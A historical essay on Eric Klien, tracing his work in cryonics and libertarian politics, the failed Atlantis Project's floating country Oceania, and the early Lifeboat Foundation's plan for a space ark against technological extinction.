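# Eric Klien and the founding of the Lifeboat Foundation

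## Eric Klien's background and the ideas around him, to 1992

The Lifeboat Foundation is a nonprofit in Nevada that aims to help humanity survive dangers that could end it, especially those that new technology may create. Eric Klien, a libertarian from Las Vegas who had worked for a software company, founded it around the start of 2002 and is its president. Its first project was a self-sustaining space colony where a few people could survive if everyone on Earth died. The foundation later replaced that plan with a broad mission statement, which names artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) as dangers.

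The foundation's origin is interesting mainly because it was so early. Scientists had campaigned against nuclear war since the 1940s, and a small research group called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence existed by 2001, but hardly anyone had set up an organisation to prevent human extinction by technology in general. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Klien came to the subject from cryonics, libertarian politics and a failed attempt to found a country at sea, without the backing of a university or laboratory.

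### Klien's career and his years with Alcor

Most of the story of Klien's early career comes from Klien himself. According to *Eric Klien*, the biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he worked from 1986 to 1991 for Time Trend Software, which made stock-analysis programs. He built up a modest wage by playing the stock market, retired in 1991 and moved to Las Vegas. He had been a cryonicist since 1989, and he served on the Investment Advisory Board of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation then based in California. Another version of the biography adds that he was for a time "deeply involved in cryonicist politics".

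Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger made the case for it in his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. In February 1993 Alcor's monthly magazine, *Cryonics*, reported that the organisation had 25 frozen patients and hundreds of living members who had arranged to be frozen.

The magazine confirms Klien's involvement in cryonics and adds details missing from his biography. The March issue of *Cryonics* (1992) describes him as a "Suspension Member", someone who had arranged to be frozen, and reports that he had given Alcor's New York group $5,000 towards a heart-lung resuscitator for treating members just after death. By the June issue of *Cryonics* (1992) he was serving with Bob Krueger and Courtney Smith on a committee that advised Alcor on its Patient Care Trust Fund, which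 pays to keep the patients frozen. This is probably the "investment advisory board" mentioned in his biography. At their meeting on 3 May 1992, Alcor's directors adopted all the committee's proposals for reinvesting the fund. One contributor to the February 1993 issue put the fund at $1.2 million, a large sum for so small an organisation, and wanted part of it made inaccessible even to the directors.

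The members of this committee, and of a second one for Alcor's endowment, resigned on 27 August 1992, according to a one-sentence letter signed "Erik Klien, Las Vegas" in the January 1993 issue of *Cryonics*. Klien gave no reason. At the start of the same issue, the editor, Ralph Whelan, wrote of the "strife and political upheaval" of the past few months. Alcor's president was leaving office, and its best-known technician, Mike Darwin, had just resigned his contract. Another letter writer, on the same page as Klien, complained that the new president owed his election to a single vote on the board, and that Courtney Smith, who held no office in Alcor's management, had announced the change to members by email. So Klien's colleague was closely involved in the quarrel. Klien's own position is harder to tell from his letter.

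The name he later chose may echo these years. On the page of the June 1992 issue that lists Klien's committee, Whelan urged readers to join Alcor because cryonics was the only "lifeboat" that would take them on when the rest of the world told them it was time to sink. The December 1993 issue of *Cryonics* headlined a notice of a price rise "Don't Miss the Lifeboat!" The image is common and may have nothing to do with the foundation. I put more weight on Alcor members' concern about whether civilisation would hold together during the century or two they expected to spend in liquid nitrogen. In February 1993 one member asked what would happen to the patients' money if the federal government went bankrupt. Alcor's outgoing president answered that a default would probably bring down markets everywhere, and that little except gold, property and other hard assets would keep its value.

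Klien spent much of 1992 working for Tamara Clark, the Libertarian Party's candidate for a seat in the Nevada state Senate. Libertarians want very little government, or none. Their candidates seldom win, but Clark had a real chance. Reason's *Fouled Out?* (1993) reports that no Republican ran, and that three polls just before the vote had her leading the Democratic incumbent, Ray Shaffer, by 60 per cent to 40. Shaffer won with 56 per cent. There were allegations of fraud, which Klien later gave as one of his reasons for wanting a new country.

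### New countries at sea

Many people supported both cryonics and libertarianism. In a letter in the March 1992 issue of *Cryonics*, a member described Alcor as "consisting mainly of libertarians" and proposed advertising the magazine through a libertarian book catalogue. The editor agreed at once. By then, some American libertarians had concluded that they would never win at home and should found their own state. Since no unclaimed land was left, they looked for a place at sea.

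The most persistent of them was Werner Stiefel, who owned a skincare company and whose family had lost its soap and candle business to the Nazis. *Operation Atlantis* (Simpson, 2016) describes the project Stiefel began in 1968, which was unrelated to the Atlantis Project that Klien started in 1993. Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which industrialists withdraw to a hidden valley and leave society to collapse, inspired Stiefel. He planned three stages. Recruits would first live together in a motel in Saugerties, New York, and get used to running their affairs by contract. They would then build a ship and anchor it outside US waters. From the ship they would build an island, which a company would own and run for profit like a hotel, with leases in place of laws.

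The motel stage more or less worked. People came and did a good deal of building, though the core group numbered only about a dozen over thirty years. The ship fared much worse. The group built it of ferrocement, wire mesh plastered with mortar, which was cheap and needed little skill. After the launch in 1971, the tide went out and left the ship on its side in the mud, where a broken lantern set fire to the wheelhouse. A concrete deckhouse, added late, made the ship top-heavy, and it nearly capsized under ice in New York harbour. It lost a propeller shaft off South Carolina and reached the Bahamas, where a storm destroyed the hull.

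Stiefel bought another ship and tried to raise an artificial island on a shoal that both Haiti and the Bahamas claimed, until gunboat crews ordered him off. He leased a base on the Haitian island of Tortuga, but lost it when officials there learned of his plans from the project's newsletter. A hurricane wrecked his next site, between Cuba and Honduras. Bad engineering explains the ship's failure, but the later failures had more to do with nearby governments, which cared about every patch of shallow water near the Americas. The project also depended heavily on Stiefel, and Roy Halliday, an early recruit, called it "basically a one-man show made to look like a movement".

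The Republic of Minerva got further than Stiefel did but collapsed faster. Michael Oliver, another wealthy American, founded it on a reef under shallow water in the South Pacific. *The Brief Life and Watery Death of a '70s Libertarian Micronation* (Craib, 2022) describes how he hired a company to dredge sand onto the reef, put up a concrete platform and a flag, and declared independence in January 1972. The king of Tonga, the nearest monarch, then sailed out on his yacht with a party of convicts and a four-piece brass band, took down the flag and destroyed the platform. The magazine column *30 years ago* quotes one of the claimants, who explained that his side "didn't have anyone at the Reef at that instant". I think this misses the difficulty, because a few settlers on a sandbank could not have held off even a very small state, and a country with no army needs other countries to recognise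 it.

Klien's own plan, a floating city called Oceania, resembled Stiefel's in its politics, its Caribbean setting and the name Atlantis. The shared name is weak evidence that Klien borrowed from Stiefel because, as Craib notes, Atlantis was the whole movement's favourite reference point. Ernest Hemingway's younger brother had used it in 1964 for a bamboo raft off Jamaica. Stiefel's project also has a link to Klien's later interest in space, since a sealed community under its own rules, beyond the reach of any government, looked much the same on paper at sea or in space. Stiefel's associate Spencer Heath MacCallum drafted the master lease that was to serve as the island's constitution, and to avoid official attention he presented it as a case study for "Orbis", an imaginary cluster of settlements in outer space.

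### Transhumanism and the fear of extinction

Libertarian countries were meant to let people escape governments. The idea that humanity might also need to escape its own machines came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. Cryonics was one part of transhumanism, a way to preserve people until that technology arrived.

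The Extropians were the transhumanists nearest to Klien's politics. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. They favoured long life, free markets and rapid technical progress, and they expected drastic change within their own lifetimes. Their circle overlapped with Alcor's. The March 1992 issue of *Cryonics* that thanked Klien for his donation also carried a column by More, and the February 1993 issue advertised *Extropy*, "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought", with articles on nanotechnology and uploading consciousness into computers. Klien could hardly have followed Alcor's affairs without meeting these ideas, whether or not he was on the email list by then. A decade later, the list's members argued over his plans for Lifeboat.

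Nanotechnology mattered to cryonicists because they needed something that could repair frozen cells one by one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler promised such a technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule and able to copy themselves. Some cryonicists found the enthusiasm for nanotechnology excessive. In March 1992 Thomas Donaldson, a regular contributor to *Cryonics*, suggested that readers take any sentence containing "when nanotechnology arrives" and substitute "God in his chariot with trumpeting angels". If the sentence still made sense, he thought, they were dealing with a religion.

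Drexler's book also described the danger that would later preoccupy Klien. Machines that copy themselves from common materials double in number with each generation, so a single escaped replicator that could feed on living matter might consume all life on Earth within days. Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem. His answer was the active shield, a system of nanomachines spread through the environment that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Because the shield would have to be in place before the threat, Drexler wanted responsible countries to develop the technology first. He doubted that any ban would hold.

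Artificial intelligence entered this literature mostly through the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. The basic argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor, and so on. In a 1993 essay that made the term well known, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. Many Extropians looked forward to the Singularity, though Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result.

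Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the sharpest dissent, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could replicate themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He recommended relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He thought an active shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect, like an immune disease. He also asked who would be responsible for the people left behind if others left the planet, and whether the dangers would not follow the emigrants. Both objections apply to what Klien later proposed.

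Such dangers are called existential risks. In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of the term as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half covers outcomes that people survive, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, well ahead of accidental grey goo, and also listed a badly programmed superintelligence.

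The Extropians were using the term before the paper appeared. On 2 August 2001, Adrian Tymes, a member of their email list, suggested that people could set up a refuge in space if things on Earth got worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who signed his message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, replied in *Re: Benefits of space access* that a species with self-sufficient colonies, especially beyond Earth orbit, would be much less vulnerable to "a number of existential risks". He gave engineered plagues and nanotechnological war as examples, but added that the casualties might still be extreme. The attacks of 11 September, which Klien says moved him to start Lifeboat, came less than six weeks later.

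## The Atlantis Project and its plan for a floating country, 1993 to 2001

Klien started the Atlantis Project in Las Vegas in February 1993, three months after Tamara Clark lost her race for the Nevada Senate. He had been her campaign treasurer and believed she had lost because of fraud. The project's *Oceania* (1995), a list of frequently asked questions posted every month to internet discussion groups, claimed that Klien had uncovered "systemic, massive, nationwide election fraud". It also claimed that the investigators had faced death threats and that the state Senate had refused to look at five boxes of evidence because its members were "too tired". In a much later interview with Vice, *Why Not Build Your Own Island Country?*, Klien said the fraud annoyed him so much that he decided "I may as well start my own country".

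### The election of 1992

The 1992 election in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had irregularities. About 6,000 of the 30,000 votes in Clark's district were absentee ballots, according to *Reason*, far more than in any previous election there. A box of them turned up at three in the morning, two hours after the registrar had told the people checking the count to go home. The *Las Vegas Review-Journal* found several hundred people who were recorded as having voted but said they had not. Exit polls had shown Clark ahead by 60 per cent to 40.

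But the absentee ballots alone cannot explain the result. If Clark had taken 60 per cent of the other 24,000 votes, Shaffer would have had 9,600. Adding all 6,000 absentee ballots would have given him only 52 per cent of the total, and he got 56 per cent. Either the exit polls were wrong or the count at the polling stations was wrong too.

Clark took her complaint to a Senate committee on 9 February. The Nevada Senate's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Government Affairs* (1993) show that she had spent over $30,000 on her own investigation, and that the phrase "too tired" was her account of what senators had told her. Richard Puckett, who chaired the county's Libertarians, said his side had "massive evidence" of wrongdoing by the election department, but that the Senate would accept only proof that a certain number of votes had gone to the wrong candidate, which he called a very difficult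 standard to meet. John Dubois, another losing candidate, said his group had not looked for or found anything against their opponents. A polling officer blamed human error for the two-day disappearance of 1,500 ballots.

By then the Senate had returned the matter to the county. According to the Nevada Senate's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Finance* (1993), the committee's chairman held a bill requesting a grand jury investigation on 5 February, after a representative of the district attorney promised to present all the evidence to a grand jury that was already sitting.

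The most useful independent evidence came from Sam Hiliard, a Las Vegas police detective on a task force investigating the election. According to the Nevada Senate minutes, he told senators on 26 March that more than a dozen deputy registrars would face felony charges. The Democratic Party had paid them two dollars for each Democrat they registered. Some had ticked "Democrat" on the forms of people who had asked to be Republicans, and others had copied names from the phone book and forged the signatures. They threw away most of these forgeries after collecting the money, and the police could find only ten or twelve that had reached the election department. Reports of people voting twice turned out to be "very minor".

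So there was fraud, but people committed it to collect the bounty. One senator pointed out that an illegal registration cheats the party that pays for it and doesn't change an election unless somebody votes under the name. Hiliard's account was incomplete because he had not yet seen the private investigators' evidence, which they were reluctant to hand over. Still, nothing he described would have caused Clark to lose her seat, let alone amounted to a nationwide conspiracy. Klien had given up on the United States before the police reported.

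### The design of Oceania

Klien first thought of buying an island, but he found that no government would sell him sovereignty along with the land. A 99-year lease wouldn't give him sovereignty either, so he turned to the open sea. He chose a site about fifty miles off the Caribbean coast of Panama, and the FAQ gives four reasons for it: no hurricane on record, mild temperatures, nearby trade routes, and water only a hundred feet deep, so that builders could raise the sea floor if they had to. The site was legally weak because a coastal state's exclusive economic zone can reach 200 nautical miles from shore. Later planners of sea cities generally wanted to be outside these zones, as Atlas Obscura's *The Dream of Building Floating Cities is Dragged Down by Reality* explains.

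The city was to consist of floating hexagonal platforms of about 1.6 acres each, arranged at first in a horseshoe around a harbour. Owners could add platforms as the population grew. The plan allowed for 10,000 to 30,000 residents, with schools, theatres, shopping malls, resorts, small parks and a landing strip for short-take-off aircraft. The project expected to need roughly $1 billion to start construction, enough for about 80 platforms and some development on them.

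That comes to $12.5 million per platform, or between $33,000 and $100,000 per resident. The estimate left out most of the buildings, which the project expected businesses and property developers to pay for. The city would also have been crowded. Eighty platforms cover 128 acres, a fifth of a square mile. With 10,000 people, the city would have had 50,000 people per square mile. With 30,000, it would have been more than twice as dense as Manhattan, even without setting aside space for the aircraft.

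People online questioned the project's economics early. In February 1994 Matthew Ghio described the project on the Cypherpunks email list, whose members wanted strong cryptography in private hands, and mentioned that Oceania's constitution would protect the right to use it. Another member guessed at $500 million for 1,000 people, or half a million dollars each. Someone replied with the higher population but asked what anybody would do for a living there. An electronic bank would need an expensive data link to the middle of the ocean, and selling water or electricity would need more customers than a new country would have. The project guessed that income might come from private banking, tourism and fishing. It also hoped to attract medical research ("Finally, life extension technology can be pursued!"), which reflects Klien's interest in cryonics.

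The project hired Sten Sjostrand as its architect. According to the project, his hotel in Saigon had come through a hurricane undamaged. Some later accounts name Jim Albea as the architect instead. *Seasteading* (Gramlich, Friedman and Houser, 2002) credits him as the architect behind the project's "pretty pictures", and io9's *Ephemerisle Is Waterworld With a More Realistic Budget* says he and Klien conceived Oceania in early 1993. The project's own papers are better evidence. In the first issue of its email newsletter, the *Oceania Oracle* (1994), Klien reported that Albea had almost finished a set of stills and would do the animations next. People who knew Oceania mainly from its pictures may have assumed that the person who made them had also designed it.

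### A country of laws

The project wrote Oceania's constitution and laws first, and never finished any other part of the country. The constitution banned taxes and business licences, and Oceania would have had no zoning, welfare or antitrust law. An act could be a crime only if it had a victim. Klien named Oceania after the totalitarian state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, hoping people would read the novel and recognise the United States in it.

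Some of the rules were more cautious about neighbouring countries than the project's slogans were. Residents could take any drug, but exporting drugs to a country that banned them would be an offence because it might provoke an attack. Oceania would not extradite anyone, but it would try people accused abroad in its own courts if the act was also a crime in Oceania. The accusing country would have to prosecute the case itself and pay the costs if it lost.

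Panama and the United States had little apparent reason to accept those terms. The FAQ also doesn't explain how a state without taxes would pay for courts or defence. Klien later took defence more seriously, telling Vice that if a private island became a successful country, others would invade it sooner or later, and that it would need a high-tech military like Israel's.

### Money and the collapse of 1994

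The project divided its work into four phases. By 1995 it rated the first, the constitution and laws, as complete. It rated marketing and architecture as 50 per cent complete and construction as zero.

The figure for architecture overstates the project's progress. That phase included models and initial design, at $70,000, and blueprints, at about 1 per cent of the cost of construction, which would be $10 million for a billion-dollar city. By cost, the project had finished less than 1 per cent of the phase, and it had paid for only half of the model. Marketing and architecture both had to wait until it paid the rest.

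During 1993 Klien got the project onto Art Bell's national radio show and into *Details*, *Boating Magazine* and the *Miami Herald*, and outlets as far away as Hong Kong and New Zealand covered it. Much of the coverage was amused. According to Atlas Obscura, a 1994 *Miami Herald* article called Oceania "Pleasure Island" and assured readers that the paper was not making it up. But the project ran out of money as the attention grew, and it collapsed in April 1994.

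Klien and his colleagues gave several explanations. In the FAQ they called the reliance on "donations instead of investments" the project's biggest mistake, and blamed the lack of any construction on "blue sky" laws, the American state securities laws that generally require promoters to register an investment and disclose its risks before offering it to the public. The two complaints amount to the same problem, because Klien meant to pay for Oceania by selling platforms to private investors through a company that would dissolve itself once the last one was sold. If the law kept him from selling shares in an unbuilt country, he had to rely on donations, and few people donate large sums to a property development.

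io9 noted that the project's website later attributed its end to "lack of interest", and Klien said much the same to Vice. He added that reaching people by telephone and newspaper advertisement had been very expensive before the web. Lack of interest seems the most likely cause, since seriously interested investors could have found lawyers to deal with the securities rules. Atlas Obscura's explanation, technical trouble and rapidly rising costs, fits the facts less well, because the project never got far enough into engineering to have such trouble.

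Klien kept going after the collapse, mostly online and on a very small scale. The *Oceania Oracle* went out five times in the first twelve days of November 1994 from a computer with a dormitory address at Tulane University. The first issue opened with the news that, after three years of trying, he could accept credit cards. A bank had once turned him down even when he offered $5,000 as security. Supporters could charge a donation, an Oceanian passport at a special price of $50, or a book called *The Atlantis Papers* at $28. The rest of the issue was a reader's proposal for a tidal power station the size of New York City, with the city on top. In December Klien announced a website with the constitution, colour pictures and animations, and a member of the Cypherpunks list passed the notice on as *FWD: Oceania WWW site announcement* (1994).

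### Two critics

Wayne Gramlich, a software engineer, became interested in living at sea because of the Atlantis Project's website. He later coined the word "seasteading" and founded the Seasteading Institute with Patri Friedman in 2008. But he thought Klien had worked in the wrong order, and in an interview with Baxter (2025), in *Seasteading is making a comeback*, he recalled thinking, "You don't even have the technology and you have a constitution?" He believed that people could practise any kind of government they wanted at sea once they had somewhere to stand. In their book, Gramlich and his colleagues recommended starting with small prototypes, selling to niche markets and avoiding any single large and risky project. In Discover's *Start Up Nations on the High Seas*, Friedman said of earlier schemes in general that people would get a wild idea and set up a mailing list, "and then nothing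 ever happens".

Klien's decision to write the constitution before designing the platforms had some merit. Writing laws costs almost nothing, while blueprints would have cost millions, and the project argued that supporters deserved to know what kind of country they were paying for. But the constitution limited those supporters to committed libertarians, and it did not show that the platforms would float. Gramlich's approach eventually ran into political opposition. The Seasteading Institute had half a million dollars from the investor Peter Thiel and an agreement with French Polynesia, but it lost the agreement after islanders marched against the plan and officials balked at exemptions from tax and labour law.

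A friendlier sceptic, who writes as Deuce of Clubs, said in *No Man Is An Island* that he wanted Oceania to exist but did not want to live there. He teased Klien for making flags and passports, "items customarily associated with countries that actually exist". His serious objection was that a tax haven with secret banking and gambling would attract criminals, and the criminals would attract the police forces of larger countries, making political conflict a greater danger than hurricanes. He reported that Klien had planned to have people living in Oceania by the end of 1995, but was instead deep in debt and trying to revive the project. He tried to talk Klien out of it. He thought a billion dollars would be better spent on taking over an American state, which would not sink. In 1997 he added a note that the project looked "dead in the water".

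### From the sea towards space

The project's small shop sold Marshall Savage's *The Millennial Project*, first published in 1992, which matters more than the shop's other items for what Klien did next. The book sets out a plan for settling the galaxy in eight steps. The second step, which Savage called Aquarius, is a set of floating cities in tropical seas. The cities would draw power from the temperature difference between warm surface water and colder water below, grow their structures from minerals dissolved in the sea, and farm the water for food. People would also practice living in self-contained colonies there and earn the money for the next step, a launch system into orbit. Later steps led to the Moon, Mars and other stars.

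Savage's book had a plain attraction for anyone trying to sell a floating city, because it made Oceania an early stage of something much grander than a refuge for people who disliked taxes. The *Oceania Oracle* of 12 November 1994 listed the Atlantis Project as the seller, and Klien asked readers who owned the book to send in reviews and type out excerpts. In his December announcement he called it a "related" book. This is modest evidence, since the project also needed things to sell and Klien did not say there that he shared Savage's aims. It does show that he and his supporters knew of a scheme for leaving Earth by way of the sea seven years before he proposed a space colony of his own.

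Later writers doubted Savage's engineering. Gramlich and colleagues dismissed as myths his cheap building material from seawater and his power plants run on ocean heat. Even an admirer who revised the plan in *The Millennial Project 2.0* gave up on starting with a large colony. He proposed small floating neighbourhoods moored to the shore, with perhaps 500 people at most, which would move out to sea in stages and gain more independence from governments as they went.

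### Klien's internet businesses

By 1995 Klien was looking for money elsewhere, and the FAQ describes him as busy with "numerous financial ventures" meant to restore the project's finances and pay its debts. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him gives some idea of what they were. He sold his interest in an online matchmaking service to Match.com and contributed to IMS, an employee-scheduling software venture. In May 1995 he launched Colossus, a web hosting company, and later that year he created thelist.com, a directory of internet service providers, which Colossus sold to the publisher Mecklermedia. The biography doesn't give a price for either sale.

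Colossus started at a good time, because the web was just opening to the public and companies needed somewhere to host their pages. Klien ran it until October 2005, much longer than the Atlantis Project had lasted. He did not revive Oceania with the money, but he had not quite given up on the idea. He told Vice that he had thought of turning a ship into a small country that would support itself by selling medical treatments American regulators had not yet approved. He bought the domain lifeboat.com with that ship in mind.

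## The first Lifeboat Foundation: a space ark against extinction, 2001 to 2003

Klien eventually used lifeboat.com for a charity instead of a ship. The Lifeboat Foundation says in its biography of him that he established it in 2002, "in the aftermath of 9/11". The earliest firm date is 18 February 2002, when Dickey (2002), writing from a Pfizer address, copied the opening of the new website to the Extropians' email list and asked what others thought of it. The opening quotes a remark about terrorism that the novelist Arthur C. Clarke made in a Reuters interview dated 5 January 2002, which the foundation still keeps on its website. Somebody therefore finished the text in the six weeks between those dates.

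The legal founding is harder to date. The website described the foundation as a nonprofit by July 2002. Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in a directory of American charities, dates the foundation's tax ruling to August 2024, but Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* already described the foundation as tax-exempt in October 2006, so the 2024 ruling is probably not the first. Neither page gives a date of incorporation. The website dates from early 2002, but the legal entity may be somewhat older or younger.

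Other people were talking about arks that winter. In the autumn of 2001 someone had posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. On 16 October the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that an engineered virus would wipe out humanity within the millennium unless people left Earth. Two weeks later a news story, *Is it time for a 21st-century Ark?* (2001), suggested that fear of bioterrorism might help old plans to send people and documents into space, though some of the experts interviewed thought fear was a bad reason to go. A member of the Extropians' mailing list forwarded the story to the list the next day. Klien later quoted Hawking's warning, but he was in much more of a hurry than Hawking, who had allowed a thousand years.

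### The argument for leaving

The foundation argued that by about 2020 technology would enable "one evil or simply clumsy person" to destroy all life on Earth, that no defence on Earth would stop every such person, and that some people therefore had to live somewhere else. The passage that Dickey copied ends before the last point, but the replies show that his readers understood the project as a plan for space colonies.

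The foundation listed grey goo first among the dangers, and expected it to wipe out all life, including viruses, within about two days. Biological weapons such as engineered germs came next, then antimatter bombs, "uncontrollable AI" and accidents at particle accelerators, which might destroy "our local space-time continuum". The foundation added that it had probably left a few out. It did not explain the danger from AI. An ark would not protect against every danger on the list, because an accident that destroyed space-time around the Earth would also destroy a space station there.

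To show that one person could do so much harm, the foundation claimed that a nanotechnology attack would cost about as much as the anthrax letters, which the FBI believed to be the work of one man. This leaves out the cost of inventing the weapon. In *The Lifeboat Foundation*, an August 2002 interview for the small space website Space N Stuff, Klien himself put the cost of creating nanotechnology at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. An attack could be cheap only after somebody had spent that money and the technology had spread to almost everyone, as computers did but nuclear weapons did not. By the end of 2020, nobody had built a machine that could eat the biosphere.

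The foundation gave a 25 per cent chance of destruction by a laboratory accident, 25 per cent by a faulty anti-terrorism system, such as a software glitch in Drexler's active shield, and 50 per cent by terrorism. Read literally, as the chances of three different endings, these figures add up to 100 per cent and make extinction certain, at least for everyone who stays on Earth. They could also be the chances of each cause if humanity does die out, in which case the foundation never estimated how likely extinction was. Or they could be the chances of three independent hazards, and the chance of escaping all three would then be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 28 per cent.

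The author probably intended the literal reading, since he or she also wrote in the same text that humanity "will become extinct later this century". Under any reading the figures look like guesses, because the foundation showed no working and assigned none of the risk to war between states or natural disasters. But the figure for faulty defences shows that the foundation thought Drexler's remedy for grey goo, or something like it, was as likely to kill everyone as an ordinary laboratory accident.

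Klien argued the second step more fully a year later, in Space N Stuff's *Lifeboat Foundation* (2003). He cited the journalist Bob Woodward's report that President Bush's advisers had found it "basically impossible" to seal off the United States. He also pointed to two attacks in the past year by people who were depressed and wanted to die, each of which killed or injured more than 100 people. To stop such attackers, he said, the war on terrorism would have to grow from a couple of thousand groups to all six billion people on the planet.

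This is a good argument against relying on the police and intelligence services, who cannot watch everyone, but it is weaker against other defences. A vaccine works whether or not anyone has identified the attacker, and so would a filter that kept germs out of buildings. To show that people had to leave, Klien needed to show that these defences would fail too. Clarke's remark that it was "hard to see" how anyone could get complete protection doesn't show that they would.

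### The Extropians' debate

Yudkowsky replied to Dickey within 75 minutes. He wrote that a refuge in space would do nothing about the main problem of the Singularity, which was coming to terms with intelligence greater than human. It might let a small crew survive military nanotechnology or engineered viruses, the two things he thought most likely to stop humanity from reaching the Singularity. He had wanted such refuges himself for a few years, under the name "survival stations", so that the survivors would have a second chance at it. But he had decided that they would cost an enormous amount and improve the odds only slightly. He thought they would be a good use of money only if the world's yearly spending aimed directly at the Singularity approached $10 billion, and he didn't expect that.

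Yudkowsky thought the next dollar would do more good in Singularity research than in a space station. He presumably set the threshold at $10 billion because he expected additional money to do less good once the research was very well funded. He was the only one in the discussion to give a dollar figure, but he gave no calculation for it, and he worked for an institute that would have received some of the money.

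Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, objected to the whole idea. In her first message, which several people quoted in their replies, she wrote that the colony was no solution because "all the possibilities of disaster go with you", and that building it would distract people from the problem. Three days later, Atkins (2002) explained that the colonists would need advanced technology to stay alive and might develop it faster than people on Earth because their conditions would be harsher. She thought a colony far enough away could escape a nuclear war or an asteroid, but not much else, and that the Singularity would travel faster and reach further than any colony. She supported space development and suggested starting with robots and the raw materials of nearby asteroids, but she objected to advertising it as an escape from technological disaster.

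Others defended the plan as insurance. Chen (2002), who had forwarded the story about arks in October, asked whether people who insure their houses sit around waiting for burglars. He would support colonies if someone found a cheap way to build them, such as a space elevator, and otherwise suggested cities floating high in the atmosphere. He also wanted cryonics patients stored off Earth. Du Pasquier (2002) thought it would be "incredibly mindless" not to try something like the ark while there was any risk of extinction. He wrote that nobody had to choose between the ark and other efforts, and that people who learned about nanotechnology from Lifeboat might even give money to Yudkowsky's institute.

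Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most useful case for the ark. Sandberg (2002) argued that if one group built colonies and another built defences against nanotechnology, humanity would have two quite different protections, which would be much safer than one slightly better one. The two groups would hardly compete and might help each other. But he saw no way to pay for the colony. Space tourism might make a small profit, but nobody would yet buy a place in a disaster refuge. In the scenarios he had played through, it was nearly too late to build one by the time enough people were frightened. He expected to go into "the nanodefense business" himself.

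Atkins and Sandberg disagreed mainly about whether one disaster would reach both Earth and a space colony. Suppose that defences on Earth have a 50 per cent chance of failing and a colony has a 90 per cent chance. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 45 per cent, so the colony lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points. The colony doesn't lower the risk at all if whatever beats the defences also kills the colonists. Sandberg seems right about plagues and grey goo, which would have trouble crossing a vacuum unless a ship carried them. Atkins and Yudkowsky have the better argument about a hostile superintelligence, and neither Sandberg nor Du Pasquier answered it.

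Atkins hadn't changed her mind by July, when list members discussed whether a dozen fortunes the size of Bill Gates's could get people to another star. She put the chance of long-term survival there at almost zero. She wanted people to get better at "the messy human stuff" that leads to terrorism.

### Ark I

Any answers Klien had to these problems are in the design of Ark I. Each ark would have 1,000 permanent residents and room for 500 visitors, according to Space N Stuff, and the first would orbit 248 miles above the Earth, with later ones further out. Eventually the colonists would repopulate the Earth and other planets.

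The low orbit is an odd choice for a refuge. The International Space Station flies at about the same height, and it regularly needs fuel from Earth to stay up because the thin air there slows it down. *Ark I*, a later design report by Dickey, Doehring and Globus with the same population and orbit, explained that a low orbit made trade and tourism easier. Trade and tourism would help with funding, which Sandberg had identified as the main difficulty. They would also weaken the quarantine, because a station with 500 visitors and regular traffic from Earth could take in a virus before anyone on the ground showed symptoms.

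The report describes a station with four wheels, each 150 metres in radius and housing 250 people. The wheels would turn about two and a half times a minute to produce normal gravity at the rim. Visitors would stay mostly in a weightless section between the wheels. Each wheel would have its own nuclear reactor and ecosystem so that it could survive the loss of the others. The air would be at a third of normal pressure but 60 per cent oxygen, which would give people about as much oxygen per breath as they get at sea level.

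These numbers are consistent, and the wheels would produce normal gravity at that speed. The difficulty is the amount of material. Strong magnetic fields were to keep out radiation. The alternative was ten tons of matter per square metre of hull, so shielding 100 square metres would take 1,000 tons, more than twice the mass of the finished International Space Station. Dickey and his colleagues knew that launching so much from Earth would be too expensive and wanted to get bulk materials from the Moon or asteroids. But somebody would have to set up mines in space first, and Klien's 2002 timetable had no step for that.

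Klien expected nanotechnology to make the ark self-sustaining. He told Space N Stuff that the station would need at least the "primitive beginnings" of the technology to keep its machinery from wearing out, and that survivors could also use it to clear plague or fallout from the Earth. Under his plan, other people would pay to invent it, and the foundation would then spend ten years adapting it "slightly". This made the plan cheaper, but it also meant that Ark I could not be finished until development of the technology Klien feared most was well under way. It also supports Atkins's first objection, because the colonists would have to take that technology with them.

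Klien proposed to deal with the danger on board by putting every passenger through "an intense screening process", with psychological tests for people who had access to dangerous technologies. A convicted murderer would have little chance of a place, though Klien would still consider someone like Martha Stewart, the television host then under suspicion of insider trading. Guards could also watch a small, closed population more easily than a country. But checking criminal records would not have identified the depressed attackers who worried him in 2003, and on a space station a single missed case could kill everybody.

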